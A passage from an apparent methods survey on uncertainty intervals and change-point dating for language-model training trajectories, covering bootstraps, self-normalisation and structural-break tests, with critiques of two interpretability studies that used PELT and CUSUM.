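The sieve bootstrap uses a model instead of blocks. As Horowitz describes it, the researcher fits an autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous *p* values plus a random shock. The researcher then draws independently with replacement from the estimated shocks and feeds the draws through the fitted equation to build artificial series. These series have no joins between blocks, and the model extends the correlations to lags that short blocks would cut off. However, the method assumes that the series is linear and that the shocks are independent and come from one distribution throughout. Errors in the fitted coefficients also affect the results. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86, a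 typical result with 100 checkpoints, the implied long-run variance is only about half of the true one, and the standard error is about 30% too small.

The dependent wild bootstrap, which Shao proposed in 2010, keeps the values in their original order and multiplies each one's deviation from the average by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. These multipliers are nearly equal for neighbouring checkpoints and independent for distant ones, which preserves the correlation between nearby deviations. The R package *bootUR* (2020) implements this method and two close relatives, one that uses a single multiplier for each block and one that generates the multipliers by an autoregression. It applies them to unit root tests, which check whether a series could be a random walk. The Python package *tsbootstrap* (Gilda, Heidrich and Kiraly, 2024) provides all four block methods and the sieve bootstrap.

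In subsampling, the researcher computes the statistic on every stretch of *b* consecutive values, with *b* much smaller than *n*, and rescales the spread of the results to the full length. For an average, the scaling factor is √(*b*/*n*). Subsampling works for some statistics where bootstraps fail, such as the maximum accuracy a run reached. Horowitz shows that about 63% of ordinary bootstrap resamples from a large sample have exactly the same maximum as the data, so their spread is a poor guide to the uncertainty. But where both methods work, the bootstrap is more accurate. *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data* (Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2012) found that subsampling is sensitive to the choice of *b*. Subsampling also requires the researcher to know how fast the statistic's error shrinks with *n*, which is easy for an average but not for an unusual measure of representation.

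Newey–West standard errors, the default in much of economics, involve no resampling. They estimate the long-run variance directly from the sample autocovariances:

*γ*₀ + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/(*L* + 1)) *γ*ₖ, summing over *k* from 1 to *L*.

To get the half-width of a 95% interval, the researcher divides the Newey–West estimate of the long-run variance by *n*, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. The weights in the Newey–West formula decline linearly with the lag, which keeps the estimate from becoming negative. Nordman writes the moving-block estimate in almost the same form, with weights of 1 − *k*/*ℓ*, where *k* is the lag and *ℓ* is the block length. For an average, a moving-block bootstrap with blocks of 5 and a Newey–West formula with four lags therefore give nearly the same standard error. Agreement between the two doesn't confirm that standard error, because they share the same bias.

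### What works in short series

With few observations, the estimate of the long-run variance is very noisy. Standard 95% intervals use a multiplier of 1.96, as if the estimate were exact. Newer methods widen the interval to account for the noise. Econometricians call them fixed-bandwidth methods because their theory keeps the number of lags at a fixed share of the series length.

Self-normalisation is an extreme case that leaves nothing to choose. Shao (2010), in *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series*, judges the noise by how much the estimate moved as observations accumulated. For an average, let *m*ₜ be the mean of the first *t* values and *m*ₙ the mean of all *n*. The method computes

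*W* = (1/*n*²) Σ *t*²(*m*ₜ − *m*ₙ)², summing over *t* from 1 to *n*,

and the 95% interval is *m*ₙ ± 6.75 √(*W*/*n*). *W* does not settle down to the long-run variance, however long the series. But its size is proportional to that variance, which therefore cancels when the researcher divides the error of the average by √*W*. The multiple 6.75 comes from the known distribution of the resulting ratio. In a long series, the interval is on average about 30% wider than one based on the exact long-run variance would be. The same recipe works for medians and many other statistics, with running estimates in place of running means.

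Shao tested the method on first-order autoregressions of only 50 values, with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Every method's interval for the mean contained the true mean too rarely. As the correlation rose, coverage fell quickly for the moving-block bootstrap and the normal approximation, but less for self-normalised intervals. At a correlation of 0.8, using moving blocks instead of theory to find the multiple for the self-normalised ratio improved coverage further but made the intervals even wider. In hypothesis tests, self-normalisation reduces false positives but also reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

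A common task in training dynamics is to compare a measure's average level in two periods. Hounyo and Kim (2025), in *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence*, simulated this comparison with autoregressive data in which the two levels were equal, so a 5% test should have found a difference 5% of the time. Their method measures how strongly the fluctuations in each period resemble a few slow sine and cosine waves, and it estimates the long-run variance from the squares of these values. The researcher can then use normal critical values, the wider ones from a *t* distribution, or critical values from a wild bootstrap with wave-like multipliers. Hounyo and Kim also tested a simpler approach by Ibragimov and Müller, which splits each period into a few blocks and runs a *t*-test on the block averages. The table shows how often each method found a difference, in percent:

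| Values per period | Correlation | Ordinary *t*-test | Waves, normal | Waves, *t* | Waves, wild bootstrap | Six block averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 28 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 54 | 27 | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 78 | 61 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 53 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 79 | 34 | 16 | 16 | 21 |

With 30 values and a correlation of 0.8, switching from normal to *t* critical values cuts the false positive rate from 27% to 11%, using the same estimate of the long-run variance. More data does not lower the false positive rate of the ordinary *t*-test. At a correlation of 0.95, every method fails with 30 values, which then contain about as much information about the mean as 1.6 independent values.

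Hounyo and Kim also compared US unemployment and inflation before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Several of the differences in their two applications looked strongly significant in ordinary tests, but neither unemployment nor inflation differed significantly at the 5% level once the tests allowed for serial dependence. Many claimed shifts between phases of training could well lose their significance in the same way.

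A researcher might apply the method to one run by comparing the 30 checkpoints from step 41,000 to step 70,000 with the last 30, from step 114,000 on. The method assumes that the two periods are independent, which the gap of 43 checkpoints makes plausible if correlations die out. It also assumes that the measure is flat within each period and that the researcher fixed the periods in advance. If the researcher picked the dividing step after seeing the trajectory, the false-positive rates in the table no longer apply, and the researcher needs a test for a change at an unknown step.

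Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. A researcher who recomputes an interval after every new checkpoint, and stops as soon as it excludes zero, will too often find an effect where there is none. *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* (2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. One version needs only the sequence of estimates, so it could run alongside training with almost no extra computation. It still requires the dependence between checkpoints to fade as they get further apart.

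None of these methods is designed for series that are nearly random walks. *Another Look at Bandwidth-free Inference* (2026) points to tests by Müller and by Sun for that case. These tests handle one series at a time, so they would not work for testing several measures jointly.

### Why a learning curve breaks the block bootstrap

This section has so far treated the measure as having a steady level. Most claims about training concern the part of the trajectory where the measure rises, and plain block resampling gives meaningless results there.

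Suppose that accuracy climbs in a straight line from 52% to 90% over 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, with no noise. A researcher cuts the trajectory into blocks of 5 checkpoints and joins randomly drawn blocks into a new curve. The resampled curve jumps by about 13 percentage points, on average, at each of the 28 joins between blocks. It shows no overall rise, because early and late blocks are equally likely at every position. An interval for the 38-point rise built from these resamples therefore centres on zero. The bootstrap also gives the average accuracy over the run a standard error of about two points, although a noiseless curve has no uncertainty, because the method treats the trend as random fluctuation.

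Choosing the block length automatically does not fix the block bootstrap when the run has a trend. The trend keeps the sample autocorrelations high over long lags, so the rule produces very long blocks, and the run contains very few of them.

The standard solution is to resample only the fluctuations around the trend. The researcher fits a smooth curve, subtracts it, draws blocks from the residuals, adds them back to the curve and fits a new curve to the result. The spread of the refitted curves across repetitions estimates the uncertainty of the trend. Horowitz describes this method for independent residuals, and block resampling or a sieve bootstrap extends it to dependent ones.

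The result depends heavily on how smooth the fitted curve is. A very flexible curve follows slow fluctuations as if they were learning, so the residuals look smaller and less correlated than the real fluctuations. A curve that is too stiff leaves part of the real change in the residuals. Cross-validation, the most popular way to set the smoothness, predicts each point from the others. It gives too flexible a curve when neighbouring points are positively correlated, because a wiggly curve predicts well by staying close to the neighbours. To reduce this effect, Chu and Marron's modified version also leaves out several neighbours on each side of the point.

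Shuffling residuals also assumes that the noise is the same throughout training. Large fluctuations from early on, when the learning rate is high, can end up in the final phase, where the noise is smaller. Local blocks limit this by filling each position in the resample only with blocks that start nearby, say within ten checkpoints. When they are applied to the raw trajectory, some of the trend is still counted as noise. On the straight-line example, moving a block by ten checkpoints changes its values by 2.7 points, and the change is much larger where learning is fast. Applying local blocks to residuals is safer, but a narrow window still contains only a few blocks that differ much from one another, so the resamples vary too little.

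### The autoregressive wild bootstrap

Friedrich, Smeekes and Urbain (2018), in *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends*, avoid moving the residuals at all. They developed their method for measurements of ethane in the air above the Swiss Alps, where clouds had prevented almost 70% of the daily readings. It has five steps:

1. Fit a smooth trend by averaging the values in a wide window around each point, and compute the residuals.
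2. Generate a series of random multipliers. The first is a standard normal number. Each later one is *a* times the previous multiplier plus fresh normal noise with variance 1 − *a*², so that all have variance 1 and neighbours have correlation *a*.
3. Multiply each residual by its multiplier and add the product to the trend from step 1.
4. Fit a trend to this artificial trajectory, using the narrower window that produced the original estimate, and record how far it lies from the trend in step 1.
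5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and use the distribution of the distances to build an interval at each point.

The method uses two windows because averaging flattens peaks and rounds off bends, which slightly biases every estimated trend. The wide-window trend serves as the true trend in the artificial data. It is smooth enough for the bootstrap to reproduce this bias in its estimates, so the interval accounts for the bias.

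Because each residual stays at its own checkpoint, the method works with noise that gradually shrinks during training. It also works with missing checkpoints without filling them in, because the correlation between two multipliers depends only on the distance between their positions. The researcher has to choose *a*. An earlier rule sets *a* = 0.01^(1/*ℓ*) with *ℓ* = 1.75*n*^(1/3), which gives about 0.6 for a Pythia run. Smeekes and Urbain found that this rule works well for unit root tests, but in the later simulations with 200 values, 0.6 was consistently worse than 0.4.

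Those simulations used a curve that falls slowly and then rises steeply, with noise whose size varied over time. When the noise was independent, 95% intervals for single points covered the true trend about 95% of the time with *a* at 0 or 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, coverage fell to between 79% and 83% for values of *a* from 0.2 to 0.6, and a sieve version had coverage of about 67%. Bands meant to contain whole stretches of the curve did worse, with coverage of roughly 60% to 70% for the autoregressive wild bootstrap. Friedrich and colleagues explain that strongly correlated data drift away from the trend in clusters, and the fitted curve follows them. Adjusting *a* helped only a little. A correlation of 0.5 is modest for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so such a band is best treated as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

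The method also assumes a smooth trend, which rules out sudden jumps. That is reasonable for atmospheric data, but interpretability researchers often want to establish that a jump occurred. If there is one, the fitted curve turns it into a slope, and the band surrounds the wrong curve. The estimate is also unreliable near both ends of the series, and much of the interesting change in a language model happens near the start of training. The autoregressive wild bootstrap is therefore best suited to slow changes in the middle of a run, such as a gradual decline in the size of the weights.

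### Inference from gradient-descent iterates

A separate branch of statistics also draws inferences from a single training run. It studies stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of training on random batches, which statisticians use to fit models such as regressions to very large data sets. They want a confidence interval for the minimiser, the weights that would give the lowest average error over the whole population the data come from.

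Successive weights form a dependent series, and under suitable conditions their average converges to the minimiser. Chen, Lee, Tong and Zhang showed in 2020 how to estimate the error of this average with batch means. Their method divides the weights into consecutive batches, averages each batch and uses the spread of the batch averages. The batches are like non-overlapping blocks, except that later ones are longer because a falling learning rate makes neighbouring weights more alike. Lee, Liao, Seo and Shin proposed random scaling in 2022. It applies self-normalisation to the running average of the weights, with the same multiple of 6.75, and can be updated during training without storing past weights.

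These methods give an interval for the minimiser, a fixed set of numbers that depends on the model and the population of data. They don't estimate when a representation changed, even with thousands of saved steps. Such a change happens while the weights are still moving towards the minimiser, and the theory treats that period as a temporary disturbance whose influence on the average fades. If two runs ended at the same minimiser but one acquired a feature at step 2,000 and the other at step 50,000, the interval would be the same for both.

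The standard theory also requires the loss to have a single minimiser and to curve upward around it. Neural networks have no single minimiser, because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. A linear probe with a suitable penalty on large weights does have one, so batch means or random scaling can give intervals for the probe's weights at one checkpoint.

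### All of these methods describe one run

Block and wild bootstraps build artificial trajectories from the values of a single run. These trajectories represent other ways the run might have fluctuated, with the same initial weights and underlying curve. Newey–West and self-normalised intervals measure uncertainty over the same hypothetical repetitions without simulating them. None of these methods can estimate how much the curve would change under another seed, because they use only one trajectory.

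In the earlier example of ten seeds, the rise in probe accuracy ranged from 21 to 37 points, with a mean of 29. Suppose the researcher had trained only the seed with the 21-point rise, used a method perfectly suited to the data, and found a 95% interval of 20 to 22. That interval would describe the run well, but it would exclude the training procedure's average rise and the results of the other nine seeds. More checkpoints would narrow the interval but would not move it closer to 29.

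## Testing for a change at an unknown step and dating it

A researcher who picks the step where a trajectory seems to jump, and then compares the averages on either side, uses the same data to choose the comparison and to judge it. Econometricians have worked on this problem since 1960 under the name "structural breaks". They treat whether a series changed and when it changed as separate problems, because the data from one run can show clearly that a change occurred but leave its date very uncertain.

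### The one-break model

In the simplest model, a measure fluctuates around one level up to checkpoint *k* and around another level afterwards:

*y*ₜ = *μ* + *e*ₜ for *t* ≤ *k*, and *y*ₜ = *μ* + *δ* + *e*ₜ for *t* > *k*.

The usual estimate of *k* comes from least squares. For each candidate checkpoint, the researcher averages the values up to it and the values after it, then adds up the squared distance of each value from the average on its side. The candidate with the smallest total is the estimated break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews this method and its extensions to regressions and to several breaks.

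Let *D*ₖ be the difference between the two averages. The total is smallest where

*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* × *D*ₖ²

is largest. If the fluctuations are independent with variance *σ*², the variance of *D*ₖ is *σ*²*n*/[*k*(*n* − *k*)]. Dividing the expression by *σ*² therefore gives the square of a familiar ratio, the difference divided by its standard error. Least squares picks the checkpoint at which the split looks most significant.

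### Correcting for the search

An ordinary test at that checkpoint gives far too many false positives. If nothing changes across the 143 evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints and the fluctuations are independent, the ratio is beyond ±1.96 in 5% of runs at a checkpoint fixed in advance, but in more than a third of runs at the best checkpoint in the middle 70% of the run. Splits at neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their data, which keeps the rate from being even higher.

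Quandt suggested in 1960 testing at the date that maximises the test statistic, and Andrews worked out the theory for a wide class of models in 1993. The resulting supremum (sup) test compares the largest ratio with the distribution it would have if nothing had changed. For a shift in one average, with the search limited to the middle 70% of the series, the 5% cut-off rises from 1.96 to just under 3.

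The search has to leave out both ends of the series because an average of one or two values is very noisy. Without this trimming, the largest ratio grows without limit, though very slowly, as the series gets longer. Some tests allow for that growth, but Casini and Perron report that these tests usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

Trimming is awkward for language models because they change most at the start of training. Leaving out the first 15% of the evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints excludes any break before about step 21,000 from the search. With all 154 checkpoints in order, the first 15% ends at step 12,000. Neither search could find the reorganisation of Pythia's output layer between steps 512 and 1,600. A researcher interested in early training can restrict the analysis to the first 10,000 steps, but that window contains only 21 checkpoints, and the researcher has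 to choose it before looking at the trajectory.

A sup test for one break can also miss a change when a measure rises and later returns to its old level, because no single split separates the high values from the low ones. The double maximum test covers this case. It finds the best fit for each number of breaks from one up to a limit, usually five, and compares the largest resulting statistic with the test's own cut-off. Casini and Perron consider such tests arguably the most useful for deciding whether anything changed.

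### Correlated fluctuations

If the fluctuations are correlated, the long-run variance should replace *σ*² in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints, the long-run variance is 19 times the ordinary one, so a ratio of 4 computed from the ordinary variance falls to about 0.9 after the correction.

Estimating the long-run variance is harder here than for a flat series, because the researcher doesn't know whether the series contains a break. If the estimate uses deviations around a single overall average, a real break is treated as a slow fluctuation and inflates it. For a noiseless jump halfway through 143 checkpoints, the Newey–West formula gives a ratio of the jump to its standard error of 5.4 with 4 lags and 2.6 with 25 lags, regardless of the jump's size. Automatic rules use more lags when a series looks more persistent, and a bigger jump makes it look more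 persistent, so the test's power can fall as the break grows. Vogelsang's 1999 simulations showed that it can fall to zero.

The Wald version of the test instead estimates the variance from deviations around the two separate averages. With a single break, its power does not fall as the break grows, and Casini and Perron recommend it over versions that assume no break. But it is prone to false positives. When nothing changed, the search finds the split that best matches a slow fluctuation, and the two averages absorb part of that fluctuation, so the variance estimate is too small. Tests of two fixed periods already found too many differences when correlations were strong, and searching for the dividing step makes this worse. Casini and Perron suggest bootstrap critical values, and the block and sieve methods described earlier can generate the break-free series needed to compute them. Fixed-bandwidth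 methods also help, but less when an automatic rule picks the number of lags.

A random walk, the extreme case, has no fixed level, so some split will almost always show a large difference. Standard break tests exclude it by assumption. Econometricians have built tests that remain valid whether or not the fluctuations are a random walk, mainly for changes in a straight-line trend. Perron and Yabu's 2009 test first estimates the correlation between neighbours from the detrended series. If the estimate is within about 1/√*n* of 1 (above roughly 0.92 for 143 checkpoints), the test sets it to exactly 1. This makes the cut-off nearly the same with or without a random walk. The test would suit a measure that climbs steadily and might change pace, such as the size of the weights.

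### A break or a fast curve?

The sup test compares a constant level with a level that jumps. With enough data, it will reject the constant level for any curve that isn't flat, including a smooth learning curve, so a rejection does not establish that there was a jump.

The one-break model also fits smooth curves well, even though they have no break. Suppose accuracy approaches its final value exponentially, with a time constant of 20,000 steps and no noise. Over the 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, least squares places a break right after step 22,000, and the averages before and after it explain 79% of the variance. For a straight line, the best split is in the middle and explains 75%.

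To support a claim of a sudden change, a researcher has to show that a jump describes the data better than a smooth alternative such as an exponential or S-shaped curve. AICc is useful for this comparison because it rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with a correction for small samples. The comparison needs checkpoints inside the transition. If a rise takes 500 steps and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, at most one checkpoint can fall inside it, and the researcher cannot distinguish a fast curve from an instantaneous jump. Adding a jump to a flexible smooth trend doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently flexible trend will bend to follow the jump.

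### Why the exact date stays uncertain

Suppose the series has one break. As the series gets longer, with the regimes before and after the break growing in proportion, the estimated break converges to the correct relative position, such as 30% of the way through. The exact checkpoint remains uncertain however long the series is.

Moving the estimated date of a jump by *m* checkpoints assigns *m* values to the wrong average. If the jump has size *δ* and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, this raises the sum of squared distances from the averages by about *mδ*², while noise typically changes it by 2*δσ*√*m*. The two are equal at *m* = 4*σ*²/*δ*², which is four checkpoints when *δ* = *σ*, so errors of several checkpoints are common for a jump of that size. Values far from the jump help estimate the two levels, but they don't help determine which side the nearby values belong to.

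Bai's 1997 intervals build on this reasoning. For a shift of size *δ* in an average, with similar noise of standard deviation *σ* before and after, the 95% interval extends about 11*σ*²/*δ*² checkpoints on either side of the estimate. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of one percentage point, that is less than one checkpoint for a five-point jump, 11 for a one-point jump, and 44 for a half-point jump. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints, the long-run variance replaces *σ*², and the interval for the five-point jump grows to about eight checkpoints on either side, or about 8,000 steps for Pythia.

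Bai's theory considers only the neighbourhood of the break. This works for large breaks, but Casini and Perron (2019), in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Structural Change Models*, show that it understates the uncertainty for small ones. Their theory keeps the length of the period fixed while the observations become denser. For a small break, the distribution of the estimated date has three peaks, one near the true date and one near each end of the series. The peaks at the ends arise because the data contain little evidence of the break, and an average over a few values can easily differ from the rest by chance. The estimate also tends to be too late for an early break and too early for a late one. Precision depends more on the length of the period than on the number of observations within it, so saving checkpoints more often is of limited help in dating a small change.

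### Four kinds of confidence set

Two of the alternatives to Bai's interval invert a test. *Confidence Sets for the Emergence, Collapse, and Recovery Dates of a Bubble* (Kurozumi and Skrobotov, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher tests each possible date as the true break date and keeps the dates that the test does not reject. If the test rejects the true date 5% of the time, the set has 95% coverage. A more powerful test rejects more of the wrong dates and gives a shorter set. Kurozumi and Skrobotov needed this approach for asset prices that switch from a random walk to explosive growth because, in their preliminary simulations, an interval based on the distribution of the estimated date covered every permissible date.

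Elliott and Müller's 2007 version allows a break at the candidate date and tests whether any instability remains. It works for small breaks because it doesn't rely on a precise estimate of the date. According to Casini and Perron's review, it has the most accurate coverage of the existing methods, but its sets are long. With correlated noise, they can include the whole series even if the break is very large. Eo and Morley's 2015 likelihood-ratio sets keep the dates that fit almost as well as the best one. These sets often cover the true date more than 95% of the time, so they are longer than Bai's intervals. Their coverage can be poor if the size of the noise varies with an explanatory variable.

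Casini and Perron's 2019 proposal uses their fixed-period theory to construct a highest-density set of dates. The researcher simulates the distribution of the estimated date, then adds dates to the set, most probable first, until they account for 95% of the probability. The set can consist of separate pieces because the distribution can have several peaks.

They compared the methods on simulated series of 100 observations. In one design, the mean shifted by 0.6, about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, and neighbouring noise terms had a correlation of 0.3. With the break at observation 35, Bai's 95% interval contained the true date less than 85% of the time, even though a sup test detected the break about 70% of the time. With the break at observation 20, Elliott and Müller's sets averaged 79 observations and the highest-density sets averaged 51.

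Single simulated examples make the differences easier to see. In these, a regression coefficient changes after observation 35 of 100, and all sets are meant to have 95% coverage:

| Size of change | Estimated date | Bai | Highest density | Elliott and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 55 observations, misses | 95 observations, contains the date | 95 observations, contains the date |
| 0.8 | 25 | Under 27 observations, misses | 27 observations, contains the date | About 39 observations, contains the date |
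| 1.5 | 36 | 8 observations, contains the date | 9 observations, contains the date | 24 observations, contains the date |

For the smallest change, the estimate is off by 35 observations. The highest-density set contains observations 1 to 12 and 18 to 100, almost the entire series. This is the right answer because the change cannot be dated from these data. Bai's interval is wrong, although it looks more informative.

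The highest-density sets offer the best balance in these comparisons, though the inventors of those sets ran the comparisons. Most of the simulated noise was also much less correlated than the noise in checkpoints 1,000 steps apart may be. For a trajectory, it is sensible to compute at least one set that stays reliable when the break is small, such as Elliott and Müller's, alongside Bai's interval. If the two differ greatly, the longer one is the safer choice.

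When the break is small, the least-squares total is nearly flat across dates, so the date that minimizes it is an unreliable estimate. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (Casini and Perron, 2019) presents a related method for estimating a single date. It turns the total into a weight for each date, combines the weights with the simulated distribution of the least-squares estimate, and takes the weighted median. In the paper's simulations, the weighted median's typical errors were smaller than those of least squares.

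All of these sets assume that a break exists. If a learning curve is smooth, they give an interval for the best place to cut the curve, which need not correspond to any event in training. They also describe a single run, and the date may differ for other seeds.

### What CUSUM and PELT compute

Interpretability researchers more often use change-point algorithms from other fields, especially CUSUM and PELT. These return a location without an interval.

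In the classic CUSUM (cumulative sum) method for a finished series, the researcher subtracts the overall average from every value and adds up the results from the start. If the level rises at some point, the running sum falls until then and climbs back to zero afterwards, so its lowest point marks the break. In the notation above, the size of the running sum at checkpoint *k* is *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* × |*D*ₖ|. Compared with least squares, CUSUM gives more weight to the middle of the series.

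PELT, short for pruned exact linear time, can find several changes. It looks for the division of the series into segments that has the lowest total cost, which is the sum of the segments' costs plus a penalty for every change. The usual cost of a segment is the sum of squared distances from its average. PELT works through the series from the start, storing the best division up to each checkpoint and discarding candidate change points that can no longer be part of the best overall division. This pruning makes it fast without changing the result.

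The penalty determines how many changes PELT finds. With one candidate break, PELT accepts it when *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* × *D*ₖ² exceeds the penalty. Dividing both sides by *σ*² and taking square roots shows that the ratio must exceed a fixed cut-off. A common penalty, 2*σ*² log *n*, gives a cut-off of 3.2 for 143 checkpoints, close to that of the sup test. But this penalty assumes independent noise. With a correlation of 0.9, it would have to be 19 times larger to give the same protection against false breaks. Without that increase, PELT will divide an unchanging but slowly fluctuating trajectory into several phases.

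Even with a suitable penalty, PELT returns the same form of output for an unmistakable jump as for one that barely passes the cut-off. The estimated location has all the uncertainty described above, and a researcher who reports it alone leaves readers to assume the uncertainty is small.

### A change at step 256

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) studies how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer of a language model to the next. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness in which a signal suddenly becomes available throughout the brain. Rahbar trains a linear probe at every layer, fits an S-shaped curve to the accuracies across layers, and uses the curve's steepness, capped at 300, as the index.

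Rahbar computed the index at 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-weight Pythia model: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, and eight increasingly widely spaced steps from 1,000 to 143,000. PELT found one change, at step 256. The index averaged 39.57 before that step and 66.02 from there on, an increase of 67%. Rahbar interprets this as an early phase of training that precedes the formation of induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue repeated text) at around step 2,000.

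The increase comes from a single value of nearly 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of fitting the curve to noisy accuracies. The other nine checkpoints from step 256 onward average about 40, practically the same as before the supposed change. From step 4,000 on, the index mostly stayed between 10 and 30, below its starting level.

A standard error would have revealed the problem. If one of ten values is near 300 and their average is 66, the standard error of that average is at least 26. The reported increase is also 26, so it is at most about one standard error. The critical value is 1.96 standard errors for a date fixed in advance, and higher for the sup test. This calculation treats the checkpoints as independent, which usually understates the standard error.

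Step 256 is also the tenth of the 19 checkpoints, the middle one. An interval for the date of the change would very likely include step 2,000, three checkpoints later, so the data do not show that the change came before induction heads. PELT detected no change in the 1.4-billion-weight model, where the index swung between nearly zero and 291.

Rahbar uses AICc to compare step and S-shaped fits to the curves across layers, and treats the data as consistent with both shapes unless the step fits clearly better. The same comparison, with a constant level as a third option, would suit the training trajectory.

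### Dating grammatical sensitivity

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained one small language model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words. During training, they tracked its performance on 67 tests of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. They measured the difference in log perplexity between the two kinds of sentence, which reflects how much better the model predicts one than the other. In nearly a third of the tests, the model predicted the incorrect sentences better, often from early in training. The researchers propose that misleading statistics of neighbouring words cause this error.

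To date the separation in each test, they used two methods. The one they call CUSUM picks the checkpoint with the largest |*D*ₖ|, without the factor *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*. The other is a search from the software library *ruptures* that looks for changes in the whole distribution of the measure. The average dates for three groups of tests were:

| Preference during training | Tests | CUSUM | *ruptures* |
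|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For individual sentence types, the two methods' dates can differ by much more than their averages do. For sentences with causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and *ruptures* gives step 8,200. For one type of question that English grammar forbids, CUSUM gives step 350 and *ruptures* gives step 9,750. These gaps are about 70% and 30% of the training run, which ended at about step 30,800.

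Leaving out the weighting factor explains much of the pattern. *D*ₖ is noisiest near the ends, where one of the averages is taken over few values, so the largest difference tends to occur there by chance. A trend makes the problem worse. For a straight line, *D*ₖ is the same at every checkpoint, so noise alone determines which one is chosen. For a curve that rises quickly and levels off, *D*ₖ is usually largest at the first permitted checkpoint, and for a curve that accelerates, it is usually largest at the last. Manna and colleagues' CUSUM dates cluster at the ends, with about a quarter at step 350, one of the earliest checkpoints, and eight at step 28,000 or later.

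The *ruptures* dates take only five values between 3,450 and 9,750, so they are much more coarsely spaced than the checkpoints. This may be because the library, by default, allows breaks only at every fifth observation.

Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the three groups more clearly, and they report a significant difference in timing (*p* = 0.0006). Choosing a method for that reason favours finding a difference, and the group averages from *ruptures* differ by less than 800 steps. The grouping is also partly circular, because a test belongs to the middle group if its preference reversed between the early and late checkpoints, so a late date is expected. The significance test also treats 67 measurements of one network as independent, although many of the tests concern closely related rules. The proposed critical phase around steps 5,000 to 7,000 depends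 at least partly on these dates and needs uncertainty intervals and more seeds, but the finding that wrong preferences often appear early and persist does not depend on them.

### How the step axis creates and hides breaks

Both studies used checkpoints that are dense early in training and sparse later. Break tests that use only the order of the checkpoints treat each gap as one unit of time, whether it spans one step or 79,000, so their results depend on which checkpoints were saved.

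The smooth exponential curve above shows how much the choice of checkpoints can move the estimated break. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the best-fitting break comes right after step 22,000. With checkpoints at the powers of two from 1 to 131,072, the same noiseless curve has its best-fitting break between steps 8,192 and 16,384.

A plot with a logarithmic step axis can also make steady progress look like a late breakthrough. Suppose a measure rises in a straight line from 52% at step 0 to 90% at step 143,000. Every doubling of the step number takes up the same width on this axis, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. The measure gains only about one point by step 4,096, but it gains 17 points in the single doubling from step 65,536 to step 131,072.

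A linear axis can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a measure gains the same amount with every doubling from step 1 to step 131,072, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, nearly 60% of the rise is over by the first checkpoint after initialisation, so the plot shows a sudden jump followed by a long plateau. If the researcher starts the series at step 1,000, the plot omits most of the change.

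Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that a transition visible on raw training steps is better evidence of a real property of training than one visible only on a logarithmic scale. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and found an early transition in the words it produced. Their concern about logarithmic axes is justified, but raw steps can also mislead. The learning-rate schedule can make equal numbers of steps move the weights by very different amounts, and early learning that slows gradually will look abrupt on a linear axis.

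A jump between two adjacent checkpoints is still a jump on either a linear or a logarithmic step axis, but how sharp it looks depends on how far apart those checkpoints are. To check whether a break reflects more than the checkpoint spacing, a researcher can save extra checkpoints around the estimated date and repeat the analysis with both evenly and logarithmically spaced subsets. The smooth exponential curve would fail this check because its estimated break moves by thousands of steps. A real jump would stay within the same gap, which the extra checkpoints would narrow.

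## How much training runs differ when only the seed changes

A single training run cannot show how a run with another seed would have turned out. Several groups have measured the differences directly by training the same network many times with different seeds. Average scores often barely differ between seeds, but individual answers, internal representations and the timing of changes can differ greatly.

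### What a seed changes

In a Pythia run, the seed sets the initial weights and the batches of training text. Other training procedures use more randomness, such as noise added to training images, and one seed number often drives a separate random generator for each purpose. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied three sources of randomness, separately and together, in an image-generating model and measured the results with FID, a common score of image quality. The standard deviation of FID between runs was 0.336 when only the training noise varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, 0.221 when only the data order varied, and 0.438 when all three varied. The three separate variances sum to 29% more than the variance when all three varied, although the two should be equal if the contributions are independent and add together.

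A simple model explains the excess. Write the result of a run with initial weights *i* and data order *j* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ.

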